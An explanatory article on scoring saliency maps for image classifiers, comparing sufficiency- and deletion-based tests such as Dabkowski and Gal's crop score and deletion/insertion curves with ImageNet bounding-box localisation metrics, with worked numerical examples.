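# Scoring saliency maps by the smallest sufficient region and by annotated bounding boxes

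## What a saliency map is and two ways to score one

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". A saliency map gives each pixel of the photograph a number for its importance to the classifier's output for one of those classes. Researchers usually display the map as a heat map over the photograph and use it to check what the classifier responds to.

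The many methods for making saliency maps often produce different maps for the same photograph and classifier, so researchers need a way to score them. One common approach feeds part of the photograph back to the classifier and gives a higher score to a map that marks a small region that still yields the right class. Another compares the map with a rectangle that a person drew around the object. The two approaches can rank the same pair of maps in opposite order, for example when one map marks a dog's face and the other marks the whole dog.

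### What the classifier puts out

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. In the design that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, a colour image passes through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small learned filters across the output of the layer below, and the grid of responses to one filter is called a feature map. The end of the network produces one raw score per class. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Because the probabilities sum to 1, a class's probability can rise when the other classes' scores fall, even if its own score stays the same.

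Researchers usually test saliency maps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The competition version has 1000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and 120 of the classes are dog breeds. A classifier therefore has to distinguish a Scottish terrier from a standard schnauzer, and the parts that differ between two breeds may be a small share of the animal.

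Neither the classifier's output nor its training labels contain locations. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a dataset in which polar bears are the only class pictured with snow. A classifier could label every polar bear correctly by detecting only the snow, and its accuracy would not reveal this.

### How saliency methods make a map

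A saliency method, also called an attribution method, produces saliency maps. Gradient methods measure how much the class score changes in response to a tiny change in each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced a version that computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel in one backward pass through the network, and takes the size of each derivative as that pixel's saliency.

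Class activation mapping, or CAM, uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) applies it to networks whose class score is a weighted sum of the feature maps' averages. Adding up the feature maps themselves with the same weights shows how much each location contributed to the score. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extends this to networks without the averaging step by using the average gradient over each feature map as its weight. Both kinds of map are coarse (14 by 14 cells in VGG, a standard classifier), and software enlarges them to the size of the photograph.

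Masking methods cover parts of the photograph and record the classifier's output. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a picture of a pomeranian with a ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the top answer became "tennis ball". Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, average many random masks, weighting each by the probability that the classifier assigns to the class when it is given only the parts of the photograph that the mask leaves visible. Other masking methods search for a mask with a chosen property. For example, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) looks for the smallest set of pixels sufficient for the classifier to recognise a class.

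### From a map to a region

Many scores need a region with a definite edge, so the map must first be turned into one. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) describe the usual method in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. It rescales the map so its values run from 0 to 1, keeps only the pixels at or above some threshold, and draws the tightest upright rectangle around the largest connected group of those pixels.

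These choices can greatly change the size of the region. Suppose a map is a single row of seven pixels with values 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.2 keeps the second to fifth pixels and the seventh, and the largest connected part is four pixels wide. Without the largest-part step, the rectangle must extend to the seventh pixel, so it is six pixels wide and includes the sixth pixel, which is below the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the third and fourth pixels, so the rectangle is two pixels wide.

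Papers differ in where they set the threshold and which of the remaining pixels they box. Zhou and colleagues cut at 20% of the map's maximum and Selvaraju and colleagues at 15%, and both keep only the largest connected region. Dabkowski and Gal cut at 0.5 and draw the box around all the remaining pixels, so a stray bright spot in a corner can stretch it across most of the photograph. Simonyan and colleagues expected a threshold alone to miss part of the object, because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part. They used the colours of the marked pixels to extend the region over the rest of the object before drawing a box.

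Choe and colleagues object to any fixed threshold because the best value depends heavily on the data and the network. They instead score each method at its own best threshold. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), the extended version of their study, includes an example with a picture of a duck. CAM's values peak on the duck's face, while those of two later methods, designed to make the network use more of the object, spread over the body. At each method's best threshold, the resulting boxes differ much less in quality than the heat maps would suggest. When a method seems to mark too much or too little, the cause may therefore be the choice of threshold.

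### Why nobody can simply check the answer

Saliency maps are hard to score because nobody can look up which pixels determined the classifier's output. Every pixel enters the computation, and the network does not record which ones were decisive. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) note in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that annotations exist for an object's location but not for attribution, because the evidence is internal to the model and need not coincide with the object.

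Researchers want to measure a saliency map's faithfulness, the degree to which it shows what the classifier's output depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the image regions that substantially influence the output and no others. A map can therefore fail by omitting influential regions or by including regions that have little influence. Both failures are hard to detect by looking at the map. For example, altering the pixels of a tumour may hardly change the prediction, even when the map highlights the tumour precisely.

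### Asking the classifier again

A decision-based score is computed from the classifier's output on altered images and needs no human annotation. The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues removes pixels from the photograph, from most to least salient, and tracks the class probability as it falls. A steeper fall gives a smaller area under the curve and indicates a better map. Their insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the most salient pixels first, so a faster rise in probability indicates a better map. Dabkowski and Gal's score, which is also decision-based, crops the photograph to the map's rectangle and is better when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises it.

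This approach is appealing because the evidence comes from the classifier itself, but the altered images may not resemble anything in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues warn, for example, that the classifier may label an oval patch of photograph on a plain background "balloon".

Poolpol and colleagues ran the deletion test on the same Grad-CAM maps for a breast MRI classifier, removing patches in several ways to measure how much the method matters. When they replaced patches with a constant black value, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random ordering of patches scored 0.355 (lower is better), almost the same. When they instead excluded the patches from the network's computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random ordering scored 0.512. Someone who ran only the black-patch test might have concluded that Grad-CAM was little better than chance.

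### Asking an annotator

An annotation-based score compares the map with a region that people marked, without querying the classifier. The most common annotation is the bounding box, an upright rectangle drawn tightly around an object. For ImageNet, one worker drew a box around one object, a second checked that it was as small as possible while still containing every visible part, and a third checked that every object in the picture had a box. In a trial on ten categories, 99.2% of the boxes were visibly tight. Bounding boxes are popular largely because all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, on which researchers usually compare methods, have them. An object mask, which follows the object's outline pixel by pixel, is more exact but takes more work to draw.

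Some annotation-based scores use the map directly. The pointing game measures how often the map's highest-valued pixel falls inside the annotated region, and the saliency ratio is the share of the map's total saliency that lies inside that region. Other scores first turn the map into a region and then compute its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated region. IoU is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

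Suppose an annotated box is 6 squares wide and 5 high, or 30 squares, and the map's box is 4 wide and 5 high, or 20 squares. If they overlap in three columns, they share 15 squares and together cover 30 + 20 − 15 = 35, so the IoU is 15/35, or about 0.43. If the smaller box lies wholly inside the larger one, the IoU rises to 20/30, or about 0.67. If the map's box is instead 45 squares and surrounds the annotated box, the IoU is 30/45, which is also about 0.67. IoU penalizes both boxes that are too small and boxes that are too large, and you can't tell from the score alone which error occurred. The usual pass mark is 0.5.

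Boxes and masks are both in use today, and the choice between them affects the results. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports that the pointing game with boxes saturates for compact maps near the centre of the picture, so it no longer separates good maps from better ones. The paper relies on the saliency ratio with masks instead. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, derived masks, outlines, boxes and points from the same objects and compared four saliency methods against each. When they switched from continuous maps to thresholded ones, the type of annotation that suited a method best changed for one of the four methods on brain scans and for three of the four on lung scans.

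A more basic problem, which more careful drawing would not fix, is that the annotator marks the object but the classifier may use something else. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises cars partly by the road, a map that marks the road is correct, but it scores worse when compared with the car's box. Choe and colleagues make a similar point about ducks. Water may be better evidence for "duck" than a duck's feet are, and then no threshold on even a perfect map of the evidence will pick out the bird. A map may also match the box because the object is large and central, whatever the classifier used. Karagoz and colleagues therefore treat agreement with an annotation as a measure of spatial correspondence, which does not establish faithfulness.

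We can test whether the annotated region matters to a particular classifier. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) does this for mammograms by filling in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and measuring how far the classifier's score drops. It compares this with the drop from filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. If removing the lesion lowers the score no more than removing the other regions, the lesion's outline is a poor proxy for the evidence the classifier uses.

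### Marking too much, and compared with what

In a photograph of a dog standing on grass, the dog's bounding box might cover 40% of the image, and a smaller box inside it, around the face, might cover 10%. If the dog fills 60% of its bounding box, it takes up 24% of the image, and the remaining 16% inside the box is grass between its legs and above its back. These proportions are ordinary. The average object category in the ImageNet competition occupies 35.8% of the image, and dogs in PASCAL VOC, an older and smaller benchmark, occupy 37.0%.

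A saliency map is over-inclusive if it marks more than a reference region, so a claim of over-inclusion must specify the reference. One possible reference is the smallest sufficient region, which is the smallest part of the image that is enough on its own for the classifier to predict the class with confidence. The other is the annotated object, marked with a box or a mask.

Suppose a classifier can name a dog's breed from the face alone. A map that marks the whole dog over-includes relative to the smallest sufficient region, because the classifier doesn't need the body and legs, but not relative to the annotated object. A map that fills the dog's bounding box over-includes relative to the dog's mask, because it covers the grass between the legs, but not relative to the box. A map that marks the face and a strip of lawn outside the box over-includes relative to either annotation. If a different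 classifier needed that strip to name the breed, the same map might contain nothing beyond the smallest sufficient region.

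## The smallest region that keeps or destroys the classification

In 2017 Dabkowski and Gal proposed two definitions of the region a good saliency map should mark. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that alone allows a confident classification. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents one. Both definitions refer only to the classifier's output, so either region may cover part of the object, all of it, or something else in the photograph.

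Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, developed nearly the same pair of definitions at the same time and described them as games. In the preservation game, a program searches for the smallest part of the image that keeps the class score high, and in the deletion game it searches for the smallest part whose removal makes the score collapse. Dabkowski and Gal used this search to illustrate their own definitions.

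### A scrap of one seal

Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a photograph of several seals. The sufficient region is a small patch showing part of one seal's face, with whiskers. They say that even a person would find it hard to recognise, yet the classifier is more than 90% confident that it shows a seal. The destroying region is much larger because it has to include the evidence for every seal in the picture.

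The smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region differ in size when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a photograph contains three seals, each face takes up 2% of the image, and any one face is enough for the classifier. The smallest sufficient region is then 2% of the image, while the smallest destroying region has to cover all three faces, or 6%. With ten seals, the destroying region grows to 20% and the sufficient region stays at 2%.

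The order reverses when the classification requires several features together. If the classifier outputs "bicycle" only when both the handlebars (3% of the image) and a wheel (5%) are visible, the smallest sufficient region covers 8% of the image, but hiding the handlebars alone destroys the classification. If revealing more of the image never lowers the classifier's confidence, a destroying region must overlap every sufficient region, since otherwise it would leave one of them intact. Real classifiers don't always meet this condition, so for them the rule is only approximate.

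*What Pixels Are Enough?*, a recent paper, shows the same effect of redundancy in ImageNet photographs with several objects of one class. Its masks, optimised for sufficiency, cover only a small subset of the objects, because one of them is enough to preserve the prediction. DAVE, a method that measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the image, highlights all of them. A sufficient region therefore doesn't reliably show everything the classifier responds to. Dabkowski and Gal wanted maps whose marked region preserves the classification when kept and destroys it when removed.

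### Evidence that a mask adds

To test either kind of region, we have to remove part of the picture, but a classifier of this kind needs a value for every pixel. The usual options are to paint that part a constant colour, blur it, cover it with noise or crop it away. Dabkowski and Gal point out that each can give the classifier new evidence. For example, a patch painted green may look like grass and raise the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe".

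Masks with fine detail cause a worse problem. The simplest way to apply a mask M to an image X is to multiply them pixel by pixel:

E = X × M

A mask value of 1 leaves a pixel unchanged, 0 turns it black, and 0.98 darkens it almost invisibly. A search program can arrange many tiny changes into a pattern that misleads the classifier. Dabkowski and Gal show a masked photograph of a tabby cat that the classifier no longer recognises, although it looks the same as the original to a person.

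Fong and Vedaldi had the same problem. In a photograph of a cup, their search added structured swirls along the rim. In another, it drew sharp shapes in the sky when it should have deleted the pole.

Both groups made such tricks harder. Dabkowski and Gal replace the masked pixels with those of a second image, A:

E = X × M + A × (1 − M)

If A is a blurred copy of the photograph, the mask can only add blur, which makes fine patterns hard to produce. But blur leaves much of the evidence in place when the scene is made of large smooth shapes, such as a seashore or mountains. A random colour with noise removes more of it. When Dabkowski and Gal trained a network to produce masks, they used the blurred copy half the time and a random noisy colour the other half, so that the network could not adapt to either.

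Dabkowski and Gal also penalised masks whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Fong and Vedaldi did the same, and shifted the photograph by a few random pixels during the search. Dabkowski and Gal caution that misleading patterns can still occur despite these measures.

### The crop and its score

To score finished maps, Dabkowski and Gal avoided masks altogether. They cut out the rectangle around all the marked pixels and stretch it to the size that the classifier accepts, ignoring its proportions. The classifier then sees an ordinary piece of photograph, with nothing painted over and no mask in which a misleading pattern could hide. The score is

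s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where a is the crop's area as a fraction of the whole image, p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the class when given the crop, and log is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels and a map's rectangle measures 112 by 112. The rectangle covers a quarter of the image, so a = 0.25 and log(a) = −1.386. If the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.8 on this crop, log(p) = −0.223, and the score is −1.386 + 0.223 = −1.163. If a second map's rectangle covers half the image and p = 0.9, its score is −0.693 + 0.105 = −0.588. The first map's score is lower, and therefore better, because its crop is half the size and the class probability is only slightly lower.

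The formula's arithmetic makes it differ from the definition of the smallest sufficient region in several ways, though Dabkowski and Gal call it almost a direct translation.

**Area trades against probability.** For crops above the 5% floor, the formula simplifies to s = log(a/p), so the score depends only on the ratio of area to probability. Halving the area lowers the score by log 2, or 0.693, and halving the probability raises it by the same amount. A crop covering 40% of the image with a probability of 0.8, one covering 20% with 0.4 and one covering 10% with 0.2 all score −0.693. The definition requires a confident classification, but the formula sets no minimum probability, and at 0.2 the classifier may well prefer another class.

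**Crops smaller than 5% of the image get no extra credit for their size.** Dabkowski and Gal count every area below 5% as 5%, to keep the score stable for tiny crops. In a 224-by-224 image, 5% is a square of about 50 by 50 pixels. Shrinking a crop below this size worsens the score if the probability falls at all. The best possible score is log(0.05), or about −3.0, for a crop that covers 5% of the image or less and that the classifier recognises with certainty.

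The probability term has no such limit. A crop on which the class probability is 0.001 adds 6.9 to the score, more than twice what the area term can subtract. A few crops that the classifier fails to recognise can therefore outweigh many good ones in an average over many photographs.

**One stray pixel can make a good map score badly.** Suppose a map marks a 56-by-56 square in the top left corner, or 6.25% of the image, and the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.8 on that crop. The score is −2.55. If the map also marks a single pixel in the bottom right corner, the rectangle expands to the whole image. If the probability stays at 0.8, the score rises to 0.22.

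*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) avoids this by boxing only the largest connected part of the marked region. Even without stray pixels, the original rule penalizes maps that mark redundant evidence. If a map marks three seals spread across a beach, the rectangle includes all three and the sand between them.

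**The score tests only one rectangle from each map.** It doesn't check whether a smaller rectangle inside would have done as well. A map that marks too much scores worse only in comparison with another map that marks less and keeps most of the probability. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) gives the example of a map of a dog's face scoring better than a map of the whole dog.

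**The score depends on the classifier.** If the rectangle is the whole image, then a = 1, log(a) = 0 and the score is −log(p). This is the cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how badly a classifier predicts the right class. Averaged over a test set, the whole-image score measures only the classifier, because it doesn't use a saliency map.

Dabkowski and Gal used GoogLeNet for their comparison, and its whole-image score was 1.366. This corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.26 for the right class (the mean is geometric because the score averages logarithms). Phang and colleagues measured 0.44 for ResNet-50, a later network, which corresponds to about 0.64. They used 50,000 images held out from ImageNet's training set, so the photographs differed as well as the classifier.

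Because of this gap, scores from studies with different classifiers are not comparable. Phang and colleagues also scored a fixed rectangle covering the central half of every image and got −0.09 with ResNet-50. The boxes that people drew around the objects scored 0.284 with GoogLeNet. Anyone comparing these two scores directly would conclude that a fixed rectangle locates the evidence better than a human annotator does.

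Subtracting each classifier's whole-image score doesn't fully solve the problem, because cropping also affects classifiers' scores by different amounts. The same central rectangle improves on the whole-image score by 0.72 for GoogLeNet and by 0.53 for ResNet-50.

### The scores of 2017

Dabkowski and Gal scored three saliency methods on ImageNet with GoogLeNet: the gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues, excitation backprop, and their own masking model. Excitation backprop traces importance from the class score back through the layers, at each step favouring the neurons that contributed most. The masking model is a network they trained to produce a map in a single pass. For comparison, they also scored the annotated boxes, a central rectangle covering half the image, and the whole image.

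The last column below exponentiates each average score to give a ratio of area to probability. A value of 1.5 means the crop's share of the image is typically one and a half times the class probability.

| Region given to GoogLeNet | Average score (lower is better) | Typical area ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated boxes | 0.284 | 1.33 |
| Masking model | 0.318 | 1.37 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.415 | 1.51 |
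| Gradient | 0.451 | 1.57 |
| Central half of the image | 0.645 | 1.91 |
| Whole image | 1.366 | 3.92 |

The annotated boxes scored best of everything tested. This is surprising because Dabkowski and Gal derived the score from the smallest sufficient region, while the annotators boxed whole objects without knowing what GoogLeNet needed. Dabkowski and Gal took the small gap between their model and the annotated boxes as support for the claim that the model's boxes are about as interpretable as human ones. This makes the whole-object box the standard to reach, although the definition of a sufficient region gives it no special status.

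The result doesn't show that GoogLeNet needs the whole object. The table compares only six ways of choosing a rectangle, and nobody searched for the best crop in each photograph. A smaller box inside the annotated one might have scored better. The rectangles from the saliency maps depended on a threshold and on stray pixels, while the annotators' rectangles were tight by design. The annotated boxes' lead is also narrow, since the masking model's crops would have matched their score if they had been about 3% smaller at equal probability.

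The masking model had an advantage over the other two methods because its training objective was close to the test. Training rewarded smooth, small masks that kept the class probability high when only the marked region was visible and low when that region was removed. The term that rewarded a high probability was −log(p), as in the score, but computed on masked images instead of crops. This similarity may explain some of the model's lead over excitation backprop. All six entries also rank in the same order by localisation error, which compares boxes with the annotation.

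The central rectangle shows how much of an improvement can come from area alone. It always covers half the image, so its area term is −0.693 and GoogLeNet's cross-entropy on these crops must be 0.645 + 0.693 = 1.338, slightly lower than the 1.366 for whole images. The smaller area accounts for 0.693 of the total improvement of 0.721, and higher confidence accounts for the remaining 0.028.

GoogLeNet became slightly more confident after half of each picture was cropped away and the rest stretched. The discarded margins may have contained distracting material, or the stretching may have helped by enlarging the object. The score can't separate these explanations. Cropping avoids painted patches, but it changes the size and proportions of what the classifier sees, so a crop that the classifier recognises may not have been sufficient at its original size.

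### Blurring a box until the class disappears

Fong and Vedaldi tested the opposite property, whether removing the marked region destroys the classification. Their own saliency maps come from the deletion game. For each photograph, a search looks for the mask m that minimises

λ × (total amount deleted) + (class probability after deletion)

where λ sets the price of deleting more. The search starts from a blurred disc in the centre and adjusts the mask over 300 steps, using the classifier's gradients to decide what to change.

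Fong and Vedaldi compare the deletion and preservation games in the supplementary materials to their paper and find that deletion gives better-looking maps. They explain that a photograph always contains some evidence for the class that a mask can delete. But if the classifier is already unsure of the original photograph, a preservation mask may be able to raise the class's probability only by introducing misleading patterns.

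Their test works with any saliency map. They rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, cut it at each of eleven thresholds (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), and draw the tightest box around what remains each time. They then blur the photograph inside each box and read GoogLeNet's probability for the class. The suppression is the drop in probability as a share of the drop that blurring the entire photograph would cause:

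suppression = (p₀ − p) / (p₀ − p_b)

Here p₀ is the probability for the original photograph, p is the probability with the box blurred, and p_b is the probability with everything blurred. For each map, the test records the smallest box that reaches each of four suppression levels (80%, 90%, 95% and 99%).

Suppose GoogLeNet gives the class a probability of 0.80 on the original photograph and 0.05 on the fully blurred one. A 90% suppression then means lowering the probability to 0.125. Suppose also that a map yields boxes covering 10%, 25% and 45% of the image, and that blurring them lowers the probability to 0.30, 0.12 and 0.06. The suppressions are 66.7%, 90.7% and 98.7%. The map's result is therefore 25% of the image at the 80% and 90% levels and 45% at the 95% level, and no box reaches the 99% level.

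Fong and Vedaldi's maps gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels, but they had a built-in advantage because the search that made them also blurred the photograph and used GoogLeNet's output. A separate check on 5,000 ImageNet photographs makes it less likely that this advantage alone explains the result. Fong and Vedaldi reduced their masks to simple regions with hard edges, and the class probability fell quickly whether they replaced those regions with a constant colour, noise or blur.

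This test avoids some weaknesses of the crop score. A faint stray pixel disappears at a higher threshold, so it can't enlarge every box. Because the levels are fixed, a small area can't make up for a weak effect. But the test still uses only the boxes that the map's own thresholds produce, and redundant evidence makes those boxes large. In a photograph of three seals, the box has to cover all three to destroy the classification "seal".

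Fong and Vedaldi also blurred individual boxes by hand. In a photograph of a truck, a variant of excitation backprop had highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850, whereas blurring a box based on their own mask lowered it sharply. Removing part of an object can therefore increase the classifier's confidence, so a highlighted region may not be evidence for the class.

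In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", their mask picked out a spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon lowered the label's probability more than blurring the jar did. Spoons appeared to be more common than jars when they looked through ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures. They call the spoon a "minimally sufficient" part of the image, but the deletion game had shown only that removing it destroys the classification. Like the handlebars of the bicycle, the spoon might not be enough on its own to keep the classification.

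### Deletion and insertion curves

Both of these tests turn the map into a box, whereas the deletion and insertion tests of Petsiuk and colleagues use it only to rank the pixels. The score is the area under the curve of class probability as pixels are removed (lower is better) or restored (higher is better).

Suppose that in a deletion test the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0 as the program removes the pixels in four equal batches. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.24. If the probability falls more slowly, to 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the area is 0.49, which is worse.

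A deletion curve drops early if the map's top-ranked pixels form a small destroying region, and an insertion curve rises early if they form a small sufficient one. The area under each curve combines the results for regions of every size, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

Petsiuk and colleagues removed pixels differently in the two tests. Insertion starts from a blurred image to avoid sharp edges, which can make an oval patch look like a balloon. Deletion replaces pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so blurring barely changes the probability. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, their RISE method scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

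RISE won on both tests, but many methods do well on only one. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion favours sharp maps, because removing a few decisive pixels early makes the probability fall fast. Insertion favours more spread-out maps, because the classifier benefits from secondary evidence when it starts with almost nothing. The paper prefers deletion because its first altered images stay close to the original photograph.

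*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) also observes that these tests favour maps concentrated on the few pixels the model is most sensitive to. It reports scores on bird photographs as percentages of the model's confidence in the whole image. Grad-CAM had the best deletion score, 9.1, but its insertion score of 80.3 was well behind the best, 93.8. B-cos, a classifier design that supplies its own explanations, came second on deletion with 14.7 and last on insertion with 36.9.

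*What Pixels Are Enough?* reports a sharper reversal on a vision transformer, a classifier that processes the image as a grid of patches. When the classifier saw only the top-ranked 10% of pixels, with the rest filled in from them, the paper's own method kept the class probability at 74%, while another method, LeGrad, kept it at 26%. When the program removed the top-ranked pixels first, LeGrad did better, with an area of 23.2 against 39.7 (lower is better). Redundant evidence could explain the reversal, since removing one sufficient region may leave other evidence for the class in the image.

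### Images the classifier never trained on

Deletion and insertion are still standard tests. In November 2026, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues reported both alongside scores based on annotations, but treated the two tests as imperfect because they use images unlike any the model has seen. Other work from 2026 measures how much this matters.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly labels an intact brain scan "tumor" but labels it "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts and leave the tumour visible. A deletion test would count this change as evidence that the blacked-out parts mattered. Blacking out patches also systematically shifts the classifier's predictions towards "healthy" across many scans, even when the central patches, where tumours are most likely, stay visible.

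Sridhar and colleagues call this missingness bias. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the classifier gives each answer on altered images and how often it does on intact ones, which is zero when the frequencies match. If a classifier answers "tumor" for half of the intact scans but a tenth of the altered ones, the bias is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37.

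They group the existing remedies into three kinds: more realistic replacements for the missing parts, retraining on altered images, and redesigning the network so that it can ignore missing parts. Their own remedy needs less computation because it leaves the classifier unchanged and adds only a small linear correction to its raw class scores. The correction is trained so that the prediction for an altered image matches the prediction for the intact one. It often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did.

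The correction may not suit deletion tests, though. These tests rely on the probability falling when the evidence is removed, and a correction trained to restore the original answer could reduce that fall. The corrected classifiers did react less when their top-ranked features were removed, which Sridhar and colleagues consider a gain in robustness.

The choice of replacement can also change which saliency method scores best. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, had a deletion score of 0.358 with black patches, slightly worse than the random ordering. When the network left the patches out of its computation, HiResCAM scored 0.417, clearly better than random. The study also replaced patches with white and with the darkest value in each scan, for which the random ordering scored 0.409 and 0.476, respectively.

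The top-ranked method also changed. Grad-CAM came first with white patches and with the darkest value, came a close second with black patches, and tied for first when the network ignored the patches. The differences between the top two methods were small compared with the statistical uncertainty. Poolpol and colleagues consider leaving patches out the most principled option, but their evidence comes from one transformer that classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

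Sufficiency tests have the same weakness. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, the class probability for a photograph of a spaniel is 0.93 when everything outside the mask is blurred and 0.34 when it is grey. For a photograph of a carousel, the probability is 0.97 either way. The search that produced these masks heavily blurred the surroundings, and the spaniel mask depended on the faint shapes that remained, so the spaniel's region is sufficient only with the blurred background.

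A common remedy, called ROAD, fills each missing pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours to make the altered image look more natural. The same paper shows that this can leak information. When a random 10% of the pixels, scattered evenly over each photograph, were kept and ROAD filled in the rest, the classifier still gave the right class an average probability of 51.6%, because the blending had largely rebuilt the picture. The 10% of pixels chosen by integrated gradients, an established saliency method, reached only 28.3%, and a solid box in the centre of the image with the same number of pixels reached 13.5%. Under this procedure, a map can score well simply because its pixels are scattered.

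The idea of a smallest region may not suit some classifiers. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) examines classifiers that distinguish photographs from AI-generated pictures. The evidence in that task is a statistical property of the texture across the picture, so there may be no compact region to find.

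## Matching annotated boxes on ImageNet

Comparing a map with an annotated box requires no altered images, so black patches and blur can't distort the result. The comparison was first used to score the localisation task in ImageNet's competition, in which a program had to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Simonyan and colleagues entered in 2013 with gradient maps from a network that had learned only from class labels. With five guesses per photograph, their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on annotated boxes. The group's 2012 entry had also trained on boxes, but its error on the same dataset was higher, at 50.0%.

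This task is called weakly supervised localisation, which means finding objects with a network trained without boxes. It is useful because boxes cost much more to collect than labels. Zhou and colleagues used CAM for the task and got an error of 42.9% on the competition's test images. They then changed how they picked boxes, taking a tight and a loose box from the maps of each of the two likeliest classes and a loose one from the third. The error fell to 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, an older network trained on boxes. The network and its maps were the same, so the whole gain of 5.8 points came from the choice of boxes.

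*Look and Think Twice* (Cao et al., 2015) scored a feedback network on the same kind of task. The method switches internal activations on or off to raise the score of a chosen class, and the activations that stay on show where the evidence for that class is. In 2017 Dabkowski and Gal adapted its evaluation protocol to compare saliency methods, and Fong and Vedaldi ran a similar test. Both papers aimed to explain classifiers rather than to locate objects. In 2020 Phang and colleagues described weakly supervised localisation as the most common task for evaluating saliency maps.

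### From a map to a pass or a fail

Dabkowski and Gal's version has five steps:

1. Give the saliency method the photograph and its true class, even if the classifier would have named another.
2. Compute the map for that class and keep the pixels above 0.5.
3. Draw the tightest box that contains all of them.
4. Compute the IoU of this box with each annotated box in the photograph.
5. Count a success if any IoU is greater than 0.5, and an error otherwise.

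The localisation error is the share of photographs that end in an error.

Before the first step, researchers fit the photograph into the square that the classifier accepts, usually 224 by 224 pixels. *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction* (Żołna, Geras and Cho, 2018) found that researchers do this in two ways. Some shrink the photograph until its shorter side fits and keep the central square. If more than half of an annotated box lies outside that square, no box drawn inside the square can pass. Others squeeze the whole photograph into the square, which distorts the object's shape. The choice changed the error of Żołna and colleagues' own method by 0.6 percentage points.

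The threshold matters more. Fong and Vedaldi tried three rules for setting it. The first keeps pixels above a chosen share of the map's range. The second keeps the brightest pixels that together hold a chosen share of the total saliency. The third keeps pixels above a chosen multiple of the map's average. The seven pixels from the first section have values 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 3 and average about 0.43. The first rule keeps five of them if the cut is at 20% of the range. The second keeps two if the share is 60%, because 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 exceeds the required 1.8. The third also keeps two if the cut is at the average.

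For each method and rule, Fong and Vedaldi chose the best setting on annotated images that they had set aside. These are the localisation errors on ImageNet's validation set, in per cent:

| Method | Share of range | Share of total saliency | Multiple of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi's masks | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Gradient | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Excitation backprop | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
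| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| Guided backprop | 50.2 | 47.0 | 42.0 |
| Occlusion | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 |

Guided backprop is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Its error drops by 8.2 points between the first rule and the third, although its maps stay the same. Fong and Vedaldi's masks rank first under the first rule and fourth under the third. A paper that reported only one of these columns could mislead readers about which method locates objects best.

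### Other scores from the same annotations

**The official metric** comes from the competition. A photograph passes only if the box has an IoU above 0.5 and the predicted class is correct. In the top-5 version, the model predicts five classes, each with its own box, and the photograph passes if at least one class and its box meet both conditions.

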